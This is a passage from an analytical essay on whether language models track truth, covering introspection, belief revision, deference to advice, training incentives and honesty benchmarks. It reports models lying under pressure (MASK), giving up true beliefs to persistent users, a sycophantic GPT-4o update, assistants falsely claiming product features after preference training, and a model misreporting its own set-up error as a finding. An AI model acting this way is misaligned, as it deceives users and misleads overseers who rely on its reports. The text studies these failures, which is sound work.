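Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, designed a task to meet the objections to yes-or-no questions. They injected a concept at one of ten labelled places in a fixed text, or nowhere, and asked the model to identify the place. Three models averaged 44 to 66% correct, against 10% for guessing. Accuracy was low when the researchers wrote the concept's name into the text instead of injecting it, and below chance when they injected random vectors of the same size. So neither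 an odd word nor the size of the injected vector explains the result. These findings still call for caution because the researchers kept the concepts that had worked best in earlier trials. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) also points out that vectors of the same size can do different amounts of damage to a model's processing, so a random vector may be a poor control.

Zou and colleagues reject the contrast between detecting anomalies and introspecting. They count detecting an internal change as introspective access if the report depends on the change, arises inside the model, and is not a direct translation of the change into an answer. Singh and colleagues require a state whose content is about another state, and they admit that philosophers disagree about what gives a state such content. Part of this dispute is about what the word "introspection" means. Singh and colleagues also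 make a more useful demand, that the model use the signal as information about its own processing, for instance to hedge or to control what it does next. Nobody injects concepts into a model in ordinary use, so for self-correction it matters whether the same features respond when the model misremembers a fact, such as the date a canal opened. None of these experiments tested that.

### Whether the truth norm needs introspection

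Gareth Evans observed in 1982 that someone who is asked whether she thinks there will be a third world war answers by considering the state of the world rather than by looking inside herself. Alex Byrne developed this into a theory of self-knowledge in *Transparency and Self-Knowledge* (2018), in which people follow the rule "if p, believe that you believe that p". Following the rule gives them a true belief about what they believe, even when p is false. A historian who wrongly judges that the Suez Canal opened in 1859 is still right when she concludes that she believes it.

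On this view, people don't need an inner sense to know what they believe. Following the rule does not check the historian's belief, since she correctly reports holding it even though it is false. But the rule's first step is to consider whether p, and if she does that by looking at the evidence again, she may find that she was wrong. Shah's argument about deciding what to believe started from the same transparency. Most of the accounts of what it takes to hold a standard also don't require observing one's own states. Proust's comes closest, and it requires only feelings.

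A language model can check beliefs in this way, by recalling related facts or running a search, and it may be able to predict its own behaviour similarly. In 2024, Binder and colleagues trained models to predict their own responses and found that they did so better than other models trained on the same behaviour. Singh and colleagues explain that a model could do this by working out internally what it would answer and using the result as its prediction. That would give it privileged access, because an observer could not get the answer from the prompt, but it requires no second-order state.

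Rechecking an answer catches errors when the second check uses something the first left out. It can catch slips, failures to use facts the model knew, dates that contradict each other, and anything a good source would correct. It misses errors whose cause is still present during the second check. The shoppers who preferred the rightmost stockings would probably have preferred them again after a second inspection. Similarly, a model biased towards the first of four options can reconsider the question carefully and still favour that option.

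The problem is worse when the fault affects the information the model would use to check itself. *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests* (2026) describes an internal change that makes models with 7 to 32 billion parameters misreport their own input, although the prompt is unchanged. The models did not notice the change and wrote reasoning that defended the mistaken version. They had no unaltered reading to compare it with. It is an open question whether larger models, or models trained to introspect, would do better.

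Introspection helps correct a bias only if it accurately identifies what causes one's judgments, and in people it often doesn't. There is some evidence that models can do this. Singh and colleagues describe an experiment in which Plunkett and colleagues trained GPT-4o to choose between products for 100 imaginary people, using randomly generated weights for features such as price. The training examples never stated the weights. When asked how much each feature mattered, the model gave answers that correlated at 0.54 with the weights behind its choices. Training the model to report accurately raised the correlation to 0.74 for new kinds of choice. The model may have been recalling a stored fact about its preferences, not observing a decision as it happened. This makes little difference for correcting a bias, just as a historian who knows that she trusts French sources too readily can allow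 for it whether she noticed this herself or heard it from a colleague.

A model could also find its own biases using the methods an outside observer would use. It could put the options in a different order, answer again, and check whether its choice changed. It would need only a reason to run the test and somewhere to keep the results, not access to its activations.

This test would also miss some errors. A model that gives 1859 by association may give it every time, regardless of order or wording. Introspection might not reveal the guess either, since Cheang and colleagues found such errors hard to tell from correct recall.

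## How models change their answers under evidence and pressure

A model that answers 1859 by association, however the question is worded, needs outside information to correct it, such as an encyclopedia entry or a user's objection. Two theories address how much a model should revise its beliefs in response to such information, one for full beliefs and one for credences.

### Two theories of revision

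The AGM theory takes its name from Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. It treats a person's beliefs as a set K of sentences that includes everything that follows from them. To revise K by a new claim p, she must accept p, stay consistent, and give up as little as possible. If p fits with what she believes, she simply adds it. If it does not, she first gives up enough of K that it no longer implies not-p, and then adds p:

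K ∗ p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p.

Suppose someone believes that the Suez Canal opened in 1859 and that no canal opens before workers have dug it. She then learns that the digging went on until 1869. She could restore consistency by dropping either belief, and logic alone doesn't determine which. AGM theorists therefore rank beliefs by how entrenched they are. Her belief about canals in general supports many others, so she keeps it and drops her belief about the date.

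The theory assumes that p should be accepted. A chatbot that applied it to everything users said would change its answer from 1869 to 1859 if a user said 1859, and would adjust its other beliefs to match, without breaking any of the theory's rules.

Bayes' rule lets evidence count without settling the matter. For a claim b and evidence e,

P(b | e) = P(e | b) · P(b) / P(e).

Imagine a question about a town's latitude with two options, a and b. Someone has a credence of 0.75 in b, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time says a. If b is correct, the adviser had a 30% chance of saying a, and if a is correct, a 70% chance. So her credence in b should fall to

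(0.3 × 0.75) / (0.3 × 0.75 + 0.7 × 0.25) = 0.225 / 0.4 ≈ 0.56.

She should still answer b, but with much less confidence than before. If the adviser had said b, her credence in b should have risen to about 0.88. With two options, under the rule, she should switch only when the adviser's reliability is higher than her own confidence.

Neither theory guarantees true beliefs. If a person has a credence of 0.99 in the wrong date, 1859, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time says 1869, a perfect update will still leave her with a credence of about 0.98 in 1859. She may also misjudge her sources. If she thinks encyclopedias are usually wrong about dates, each accurate one will move her further from the truth, even though she follows Bayes' rule. Coherent revision has to fit only her earlier credences and her view of the evidence, and both can be wrong. A model's coherence is worth measuring,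 but it does not show how well truth governs the model's beliefs.

### Advice from another model

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, gave language models the role of the person receiving advice. Most of their results are for Gemma 3 12B, which answered 2,000 two-option questions about the latitudes of cities. In a second prompt, they told Gemma that another language model, with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%, had answered the same question. They had invented this model and its answer, which agreed with Gemma's, disagreed with it, or was blanked out. They also either showed Gemma its own first answer or replaced it with "xx". They measured Gemma's confidence from its calibrated output probabilities.

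Gemma changed its answer in 13.1% of trials when its first answer was visible and in 32.5% when it was hidden. The changes in the hidden condition can only loosely be called changes of mind, because Gemma had no access to its first answer. Even without advice, it gave a different answer in roughly one in eight hidden-answer trials, going by the published averages, because its answers are sampled at random and the prompt had changed slightly. The comparison is clearer in trials with opposing advice, where Gemma switched 85.0% of the time when its first answer was hidden and 39.2% when it was visible.

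Seeing its own answer made Gemma more confident even without advice. Its confidence was 0.21 too high on average when the answer was visible and almost exactly right when it was hidden. Seeing the first answer made Gemma less likely to change it only when the answer was presented as its own. When the prompt attributed the answer to a different model, Gemma switched about equally often whether the answer was visible or hidden. Gemma did not simply copy the answer it saw. The experimenters gave it a task it always got right, picking the even number out of two, and replaced its answer with the wrong one. Gemma changed the wrong answer 74.5% of the time and kept it in about a quarter of trials.

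People also come to like an option more after choosing it. A person who has forgotten why she made a choice may be right to give it some weight, because she presumably had reasons. This justification does not apply to Gemma, because it had the same question and the same weights as before, so its earlier answer gave it no information about latitudes that it could not produce again.

Gemma also gave opposing advice too much weight. When its answer was hidden, its confidence in that answer fell 2.58 times as much as Bayes' rule prescribes if the adviser disagreed, and rose 1.095 times as much if the adviser agreed. When its answer was visible, its confidence fell 2.0 times as much as prescribed after opposing advice, once Kumaran and colleagues subtracted the boost from seeing the answer. In the worked case, a fall 2.58 times as large as prescribed would take a credence of 0.75 to about 0.27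 instead of 0.56, and the person would wrongly switch to a.

Part of the difference between opposing and supporting advice comes from the probability scale, because a credence of 0.75 has more room to fall than to rise. In the worked case, a model that treated all advice as two and a half times as strong as it was, measured in log-odds, would have ratios of about 2.6 for opposing advice and 1.7 for supporting advice. Gemma's ratio for supporting advice is 1.095, well below 1.7, so some real asymmetry probably remains.

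The points at which Gemma switched do not depend on such ratios. A Bayesian should switch to an adviser's answer only if her confidence in her own is lower than the adviser's accuracy. With its answer hidden, Gemma was as likely as not to switch at confidences of 77%, 92% and 96% when the advisers were right 50%, 60% and 70% of the time. It would usually abandon an answer it was 70% sure of on the advice of someone who was right only half the time.

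GPT-4o showed both patterns. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, also stuck to its own answers when it could see them, but its output probabilities were not available to test for the other pattern. These models, all now old, did respond to evidence, switching more often when the adviser was more accurate and when their own confidence was lower. But they also favoured an answer because it was their own, and they gave disagreement too much weight. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that training on human preferences may have taught the models to defer, though deference alone would not explain why they stuck to their own visible answers.

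### Predictable changes of mind

Before the adviser in the worked case speaks, the person with a credence of 0.75 can work out what to expect. She thinks there is a 40% chance that the adviser will say a, which would take her down to 0.5625, and a 60% chance of b, which would take her up to 0.875. Her expected credence afterwards is

0.4 × 0.5625 + 0.6 × 0.875 = 0.75,

which is the credence she has already. This is the martingale property, and it holds for a Bayesian whatever evidence she is about to get. If she expected to be surer tomorrow, she would have reason to be surer today.

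He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turned this property into a test. They fitted the line

Δb = β₁ · b_prior + β₀ + ε,

where b_prior is the credence before a step of reasoning and Δb is the change that follows. The Martingale Score is β₁, which should be zero. A positive score means that high credences tend to rise further and low ones to fall further, which He and colleagues call belief entrenchment. With a score of 0.1, a claim that starts at 0.8 gains 0.05 more per step, on average, than one that starts at 0.3.

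One study tested six models on questions from forecasting sites, contested opinions from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, and whether a conference accepted a submitted paper. Each model reasoned step by step with no special prompt, with a prompt to stay open to being wrong, or with a prompt to argue only for what it already believed. Of the 54 combinations of model, question type and prompt, 51 had positive scores, 48 of them statistically distinguishable from zero. The average score was 0.037 for forecasting, 0.086 for the papers and 0.103 for the opinions. The prompt to stay open to being wrong made little difference overall.

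Imprecise measurement alone could not easily produce this result. Suppose a perfect Bayesian's credences vary across questions with variance v, and each reading adds an independent random error with variance s². A reading that is too high by chance will usually be followed by a lower one, so her score will be about −s²/(v + s²). Random error therefore pushes the score below zero, and the true scores may be higher than those reported.

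Systematic error is harder to rule out. A second model, usually GPT-4o, supplied the credences by reading the reasoning. It was instructed to give its own estimate, as an independent observer, after each step, so the score may partly reflect how easily one-sided reasoning persuades GPT-4o. Estimates from other models and two human raters correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.72 to 0.88, but raters can agree closely and still share a bias toward confident prose. Oddly, all three negative scores came from the prompt to argue only for existing beliefs, which should have produced the most entrenchment.

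The model may also have been too cautious at the start. Suppose a model has good grounds for a credence of 0.9 in some claims and 0.1 in others, but first states 0.82 and 0.18. If reasoning moves it to 0.9 and 0.1, its score will be 0.25, although it has only corrected its initial caution. This would still violate the martingale property, because its first credences were wrong in a predictable direction, but the reasoning would have improved them.

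Accuracy can distinguish entrenchment from the correction of timidity, because correcting timidity should improve forecasts. He et al. found instead that combinations with larger scores had worse Brier scores (the mean squared difference between stated probabilities and outcomes). With a score near zero, forecasts were slightly better than answering 50% every time, and with a score of 0.04 they were worse. The association remained after controlling for the model and the prompt, though it does not prove that entrenchment caused the errors. Timidity is therefore unlikely to be the main explanation for the forecasting results. It could still explain the higher scores for the papers and opinions. The study found no link between score and accuracy for the papers, and the opinions have no answer key.

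A model's earlier answers can also change its later ones, even when they add no new evidence. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B answer the same multiple-choice question many times in a row, with its previous answers in view. Its average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Starting the list with five answers that the model had given separately removed most of the drift. Kim and colleagues suggest that the list gives the model information about its own uncertainty. This settling makes the model's probabilities more consistent with one another, but would not correct an error it makes every time.

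### Coherence in larger models and longer interactions

Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, checked the size of models' updates as well as their direction. In one of their examples, a text says "I prefer reading social observers" and continues "My favourite author is", and the options include Jane Austen and William Shakespeare. Bayes' rule says how far the remark should shift the odds between any two options c₁ and c₂:

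log [P(c₁ | x) / P(c₂ | x)] − log [P(c₁) / P(c₂)] = log [P(x | c₁) / P(x | c₂)].

The left side is the observed update, which is how much the remark x changes the log-odds of the two authors. The right side is the expected update, which is how much more likely the model considers the remark when the speaker admires Austen than when the speaker admires Shakespeare. The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient is the correlation between the two sides over 6,460 comparisons.

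It ranged from 0.48 for the smallest GPT-2 to 0.74 for a Qwen 2.5 model with 14 billion parameters, and it rose steadily with the logarithm of model size (r = 0.906). But every model updated too little, and even in the largest models the observed updates grew less than half as fast as the expected ones. These were all base models of at most 14 billion parameters, so the trend may not continue in today's much larger chatbots.

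Both sides of the equation come from the model, so the coefficient measures whether the model updates in line with its own view of the evidence, even if that view is false. A model that wrongly thought Austen's admirers disliked social observers could score perfectly by updating away from Austen.

The base models shifted their answers too little, while Gemma shifted its answers too far when an adviser disagreed with it. Post-training might explain the difference, but so might the tasks. In one, models had to draw an inference from a passing remark, and in the other they were told outright how reliable the adviser was.

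Coherence also seems to fade as an interaction goes on. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, had three open models play games against opponents with hidden strategies, cards or roles. In the simplest game, each player chose A or B in every round. If one type of opponent plays A 80% of the time and another type 40%, each A should double the odds that the opponent is of the first type, whether it comes in round 2 or round 10. Sobotka and colleagues trained probes to read the model's estimate from its activations and compared changes in that estimate with the Bayesian ones. The coherence coefficient fell below half its starting value by round 10 in this game, and by the third turn in a poker game and a game of hidden identities. Llama 3.1 70B's updates were about the right size early in the simple game but too small later on.

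Some of the decline may be measurement error. Late in a game, the right credence is often close to 0 or 1, where a small error in reading the probability produces a large error in its log-odds. But another of their findings is consistent with a real decline. The opponent's first and most recent moves were the easiest to read from Llama's activations, and the moves in between were the hardest, so the model may have been neglecting part of its evidence.

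Updating a belief also achieves little if the model does not act on it. In the simple game, the model would have earned more in about 95% of games if it had played the best reply to the belief decoded from its activations.

### Pressure without evidence

In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) tested whether models would keep five well-established beliefs under pressure: that Madrid, not Barcelona, is the capital of Spain, that the Moon landings happened, that evolution is true, that the Earth is round and that 2 + 2 = 4. They gave a series of 20 challenges to eight models available in October 2025 and eight successors available in February 2026. Some challenges appealed to friendship or partnership, though a user who says "trust me, we are friends" has given no evidence about the capital of Spain. Others relied on the argument that a model has only statistics about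 text and so cannot know anything, or on the model's own earlier concessions.

Every model gave in at least once. The older ones typically gave in within three to eight turns, and in one exchange GPT-4o went on to describe how the horizon, the sun and the stars would look from a flat Earth. Several of the newer models, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, rejected the appeals to friendship, but the sceptical arguments were more effective against them. A typical newer model first conceded that its confidence was "merely distributional weight", then accepted that this applied to facts about the world, and finally withdrew the belief.

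Sokol and colleagues set a demanding test. They ran each series five times and counted a model as giving way at a turn if it did so in any of the five runs. They also counted suspending judgment as giving way, though it is a much smaller error than asserting that the Earth is flat. They excluded replies that were openly hypothetical, but a model might have played along without saying so. They did not test people, some of whom might also make strange claims after 20 rounds of the same treatment. The results show that a determined user could talk these models out of almost anything, but not how often this happens in ordinary use.

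Sokol and colleagues report that the newer models held on to their answers while they had a rebuttal and withdrew them when they ran out. This is poor revision on either theory, though it can look like respect for argument. Someone who meets an apparently valid argument that she does not know that 2 + 2 = 4 has to accept the conclusion or reject a premise, and the premises about knowledge and statistics are far less certain than the sum (in AGM terms, less entrenched). She can say that something must be wrong with the argument even if she doesn't know what.

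Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, looked for a property of beliefs that predicts which ones will move. A model may give equal support to "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway" but also find "Oslo is in Sweden" plausible, which makes its belief about Oslo more fragile. They define the stability of a belief P as

γ(P) = the share of other claims x that the model does not disbelieve for which Pr(P | x) > t,

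where t is the lowest probability at which the model counts as believing anything in that subject. They estimate the probabilities with a probe on sentences of the form "Given x, P".

Dies and colleagues paired beliefs that had similar probabilities but different stability, and challenged each one three times as a disagreeing user might. The less stable beliefs moved more, on average, in 30 of 36 combinations of model and subject. The effects were small, and in 24 of the 36 the margin of error included zero. So a model's resistance to pressure seems to depend a little on how well a belief fits with its other beliefs, not just on how strongly it holds that belief. Resisting on that basis would be sensible only if the other beliefs are mostly true. As Dies and colleagues point out, a false judgment that withstood all counterevidence would be highly stable.

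### Correcting errors without new evidence

Sometimes a system can recheck its first answer even though nobody has objected and no new information has arrived. Further thought can help real reasoners because, unlike an ideal Bayesian, they do not already know everything that follows from their evidence. For example, someone who has calculated 347 × 28 as 9,616 can work out 347 × 30, subtract 347 × 2, and find that the answer is 9,716.

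In an early study, *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), Huang and colleagues asked models to review and correct their own answers to reasoning problems without outside feedback. Accuracy did not improve, and it often fell. Some previous studies had found gains, but they had used the correct answers to decide when a model should stop revising, which kept it from changing right answers. Asking a model to look for mistakes also implies that there are some, so models that give too much weight to criticism, as Gemma did, would be likely to abandon right answers.

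Those results no longer describe the leading models. Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers rewards any habit that leads to the right result, including checking steps and abandoning false starts. Current reasoning models do both within a single reply, before the user sees an answer. In the study by He and colleagues, DeepSeek R1, which had this kind of training, was significantly less entrenched than the other models, and its credences were more likely to move toward the truth. But R1 was only one model, and He and colleagues had not set out to study reasoning models systematically.

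Models still show weaknesses in open-ended work. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, has tested models on its own staff's tasks. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment in which GPT-6 Astra evaluated other models but gave them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs could not return any answer. The missing answers were a clear sign that something had gone wrong, and Haugeland's committed physicist would have suspected her instrument. GPT-6 Astra noticed them but did not trace them to its own set-up, and presented them as a key finding about the other models' abilities.

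*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported on six models, including the two in the title, which were then the strongest on Epoch's index of capabilities. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Work can fall short for many reasons besides uncorrected errors, so this is weaker evidence about self-correction than the pilot experiment that GPT-6 Astra misread.

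Models do better when outcomes show whether they were right. Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that Claude Fable 5.2 and two versions of Gemini 4 were the first models to improve substantially over ten playthroughs of a board game. Losing a game gives a player evidence that her strategy was bad, even if it seemed good to her. Much of what people ask chatbots has no outcome to check an answer against, or has one that comes long after the conversation ends.

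### Editing a fact in the weights

Model editing seems to offer a way to make a correction last beyond a single conversation. In a common family of methods, researchers find a layer where the model appears to store a fact, such as the canal's opening date. They treat a weight matrix W in that layer as a memory that returns a value v when it receives a key k. They then look for a new matrix W′ such that

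W′k = v_new,

while the values for other keys change as little as possible. After the edit, a model that used to say 1859 says 1869.

AGM revision also gives up as little as possible, but it requires the remaining beliefs to be consistent, so it drops anything that contradicts the new date. An edit preserves the model's other stored associations, including those that depended on the old date. The edited model may therefore give 1869 when asked directly and still say that ships were using the canal in 1862.

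Hase and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, argue that the field has not said what a correct edit would be. If a model learns that the Suez Canal opened in 1869, how much its credence in related claims should change depends on the rest of its evidence, which the new fact alone does not supply. They trained a small language model on artificial data for which they could calculate the correct Bayesian credences, then compared the edited model against them. Edits succeeded on the target sentence, but the model's probabilities for related sentences often differed from the Bayesian ones. They also ask whether editing changes a belief at all, since a network that can simulate many speakers may have stored what one kind of speaker would say.

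Better methods might also update the answers that depend on an edited fact. But the person who edits the weights has already decided what is true, and the model gets the new date without any evidence for it. The same procedure could install a wrong date, such as 1859, just as easily. Similarly, a person who wakes up with a corrected belief about the canal and no idea why it changed has a true belief, but she did not revise it herself.

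## What training rewards in place of truth

Developers can edit single facts into a model's weights, but the model learns almost everything else in training, where nobody chooses the facts one by one. An algorithm adjusts the weights to improve a score, called a proxy objective, which is a measurable substitute for what the developer wants. Scores for predicting text, answering test questions and pleasing raters often reward true answers, but each also rewards some false ones.

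### Matching what people wrote

A scoring rule for probabilities is proper if reporting one's actual credence gives the best expected score. The Brier score is proper, so a forecaster with a credence of 0.3 in rain expects the best score from reporting 0.3. Pretraining uses another proper rule, log loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that gave that token a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69, and one that gave it 0.01 has a loss of 4.61.

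Suppose that 30% of the passages that date the opening of the Suez Canal say 1859 and the rest say 1869. If a model gives 1859 a probability of q and 1869 the remainder, its expected loss is

L(q) = −0.3 ln q − 0.7 ln(1 − q).

The average loss is lowest at q = 0.3, where it is 0.61. A model that was nearly certain of the right date and gave 1859 a probability of only 1% would have an average loss of 1.39, more than twice as much. Training would therefore raise that 1% towards 30%, and a model that samples from its probabilities would then write the false date about three times in ten.

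Under an improper rule, such as a loss of 1 minus the probability of the actual token, the expected loss would be 0.3 + 0.4q, and the model would do best by never writing 1859. That would help with the canal, but it would also remove the truth wherever most writers are wrong. Log loss is good at preserving uncertainty, but the model is scored on what somebody wrote, while a forecaster is scored on whether it rained, so the model's uncertainty is about the writing rather than the facts. If a developer used log loss to score answers to "did the canal open in 1859?" against the facts, the best report for anyone with good evidence would be a probability close to 0.

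The 30% figure is also an average over many kinds of text. Engineering histories might give 1859 in 2% of cases and hurried school essays in 60%, and a model lowers its loss by distinguishing the two. Having the correct facts helps with this. An essay that has already misdated the Crimean War is more likely to misdate the canal, but a model can use that clue only if it has the dates of the war. If a teacher has crossed out 1859, a model needs the right date to predict what she wrote above it.

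More generally, facts are useful to a predictor because many sentences can have the same fact as their cause. The opening of the Suez Canal in 1869 explains newspaper reports from that November, ships' logs from 1870 and articles about the 150th anniversary in 2019. Independent mistakes tend to differ, so a wrong date usually helps predict little except text that repeats it. Othello-GPT is a small example of the same effect, since it learned to represent the board although its training only rewarded predicting moves. The incentive to represent the facts should be strongest where many writers had independent contact with the subject, and weakest for popular misconceptions, where many writers make the same mistake.

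### Errors learned from faultless text

Kalai and Vempala argued in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) that a base model would still "hallucinate", or produce plausible falsehoods, even if its training text contained no falsehoods. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues extended the argument in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know". They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates.

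Their proof connects writing statements with the simpler task of sorting them into valid ones and errors. Any language model can do the sorting if one counts a statement as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible errors. In a test set with equal numbers of valid statements and random errors, the model will sort some share of them wrongly. Kalai and colleagues prove that

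rate of written errors ≥ 2 × (share sorted wrongly) − |V|/|E| − δ.

Here |V| is the number of valid statements, and δ is the difference between the model's probability and the training text's probability for statements above the cut-off. Log loss tends to keep δ small, because a model with a large δ could lower its loss by rescaling those probabilities. So if possible errors far outnumber valid statements, a well-trained base model that cannot tell them apart will also produce errors.

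Birthdays are the clearest case because no pattern predicts a person's birthday. If the training text didn't include someone's birthday, the model can't distinguish the right date from the other 364. But it has learned that a date usually follows "was born on", so it writes one.

The researchers use an idea of Alan Turing's to estimate how often this happens. If 20 of a birdwatcher's 100 sightings are of species she has seen only once, the chance that her next sighting is of a new species is about 20%. Likewise, if 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Models rarely make mistakes about capital cities, which appear many times. The estimate fits less well for references to books and articles, which models have often invented even though most real titles appear in several places. *Evaluating large language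 models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) suggests that neural networks may be a poor way to store titles.

The bound applies to base models that match their training text. A program that looked up answers in a database and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate, though it would predict text very badly. A model that spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates may not be making a mistake, since nothing in its evidence favours one date. The mistake comes when the software samples one date and the reply presents it as the answer.

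### Marks for right answers

Post-training could teach a model to say "I don't know" in such cases, but the usual tests discourage it. They give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. A guess with a 20% chance of being right earns 0.2 points on average and "I don't know" earns 0, so guessing is the better policy whenever it has any chance of being right.

Penalties for errors change this, as in the tests of whether models decline when the stakes are high. If an error costs 3 points, the same guess is worth −2.2 points on average, and answering is worthwhile only when the chance of being right is above 75%. (The 2025 paper prints a penalty of 2 beside the 75% threshold, but its own formula gives 3, as does the 2026 version in *Nature*.)

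Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues reviewed give no credit for declining to answer, and the tenth gives very little. A developer who compares models by accuracy may therefore choose one that guesses over one that declines more often. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost everything and got more than three quarters wrong, but it still scored slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often declined.

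They then tested a simple remedy on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered a question twice, compared its answers, and declined to answer if they disagreed. The remedy lowered all four models' ordinary accuracy, with GPT-5 falling from 0.49 to 0.42 and Grok 4 from 0.49 to 0.36. When the researchers stated the scoring rule in the question and penalized errors by the equivalent of 1 point, the remedy raised every model's score, with GPT-5's rising from 0.18 to 0.30.

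This is good evidence that accuracy scores can make a more careful system look worse. It is less direct evidence about why models guess, because the experiment changed how the answers were scored, not how the models were trained. Benchmarks influence training partly because developers use them to decide which methods and models to keep. Scoring affects training more directly in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards when the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else.

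Right-or-wrong grading rewards truth in the choice of answer, since the best policy is to give whichever answer seems most likely to be true. But it ignores confidence, so a model with a credence of 0.2 in its answer gets the same mark as one with a credence of 0.99 in the same answer. As Owens's quiz example suggests, guessing is sensible when silence would lose the prize, but a chatbot's user usually wants to know that the answer is a guess.

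### Approval as a reward

Much of what people ask chatbots has no answer key, so developers use human preferences instead. The reward model turns raters' choices into scores, and reinforcement learning can then magnify a small preference. Suppose that 55% of raters choose the reply that gives way to the user about the canal over the one that stands by 1869. The fitted gap between the scores is ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. Under the training objective with the KL penalty, the ideal model writes each reply y to a prompt x with a probability proportional to

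π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β).

If β is 0.1, the odds of giving way are multiplied by e², or about 7.4. A model that used to give way half the time would do so 88% of the time, even though the raters were almost evenly split. Real training stops short of this theoretical result and covers many prompts at once, but it also makes giving way more likely.

Raters can also reward errors unintentionally. A rater who doesn't know when the Suez Canal opened can't favour the answer 1869 because it is true, but she can favour the reply that sounds better informed. A model can therefore get more approval for a false answer by making it more persuasive. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes how rewarding length and confidence can lead a model to produce detailed fabrications. Reinforcement learning can also damage calibration. Kalai and colleagues reprint results showing that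 GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning.

Raters also often prefer true answers, since people dislike errors they notice. Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that training on human preferences has reduced conspiracy theories and common misconceptions in models' answers. Most pretraining text may repeat these falsehoods, but an informed rater can recognise them. Preference training is likely to do harm where raters cannot check a claim or want it to be true.

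In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. The company began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that training combines many reward signals, including whether answers are correct, follow the Model Spec and please users, and that the update added one based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI thought that the new signal and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In its first statement, quoted in Willison (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

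OpenAI's tests before the launch had mostly looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the model. Some expert testers reported that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead because of the users' response. It had used approval both to train the model and to check it, and a check based on approval is poor at catching a model that has learned to win approval at the expense of accuracy.

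OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and no published experiment separates the effects. The account still shows that sycophancy depends on the mix of rewards, not just on whether they include human approval, because the earlier version was also trained with human feedback and OpenAI considered its replies more balanced.

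### Saying one thing and believing another

If a model gives a false answer to please someone, training may have changed what it believes or only what it says. *The MASK Benchmark* tries to distinguish these cases by testing the model on the same fact in two ways. One prompt gives the model a reason to state a falsehood. The others are neutral questions, such as what the US poverty rate was in 2020. The benchmark treats a consistent answer to the neutral questions as the model's belief, and classifies the statement made under pressure as a lie if it contradicts that belief.

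The full test has 1,500 handwritten cases. According to *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025), they include situations in which the model has a reason to misreport private information, must decide whether to stand by a falsehood it has already stated, or has to continue a draft that contains a falsehood. Among the 30 models tested, Grok 2 lied in 63.0% of cases, GPT-4o in 44.5% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6%. Many of the other answers were evasive or came from models with no consistent belief on the matter, so the answers that weren't lies were not all honest.

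Models trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87 across 27 models) but less honest (a correlation of −0.60). When the researchers later removed the pressure and asked GPT-4o whether its earlier answer had been true, its reply matched the benchmark's classification 83.6% of the time.

These results suggest that models often had the right answer when they gave a wrong one. That is bad for honesty but somewhat encouraging for truth-tracking, since a system has to represent the facts to contradict them so regularly. Not every case is clearly a lie, however. The test does not measure intent to mislead, which is only assumed from the situation, and some models may have treated the prompt as a writing task, like a copywriter who drafts a press release she does not believe. Instructing Llama 2 7B to be honest raised its honesty by 12.2 percentage points,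 which fits that explanation for at least some cases.

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compares models before and after preference training. The term comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who distinguished liars, who pay attention to the truth in order to hide it, from bullshitters, who don't care whether what they say is true. In the main experiment, a shopping assistant advised a customer who wanted a product with a certain feature. The assistant's information showed that the cheapest product had the feature, showed that it lacked the feature, or left the question open, with 1,200 scenarios of each kind. The table shows how often Llama 3 8B claimed that the product had the feature, before and after training on user satisfaction.

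| What the assistant knew | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| The product had the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing about the feature | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacked the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

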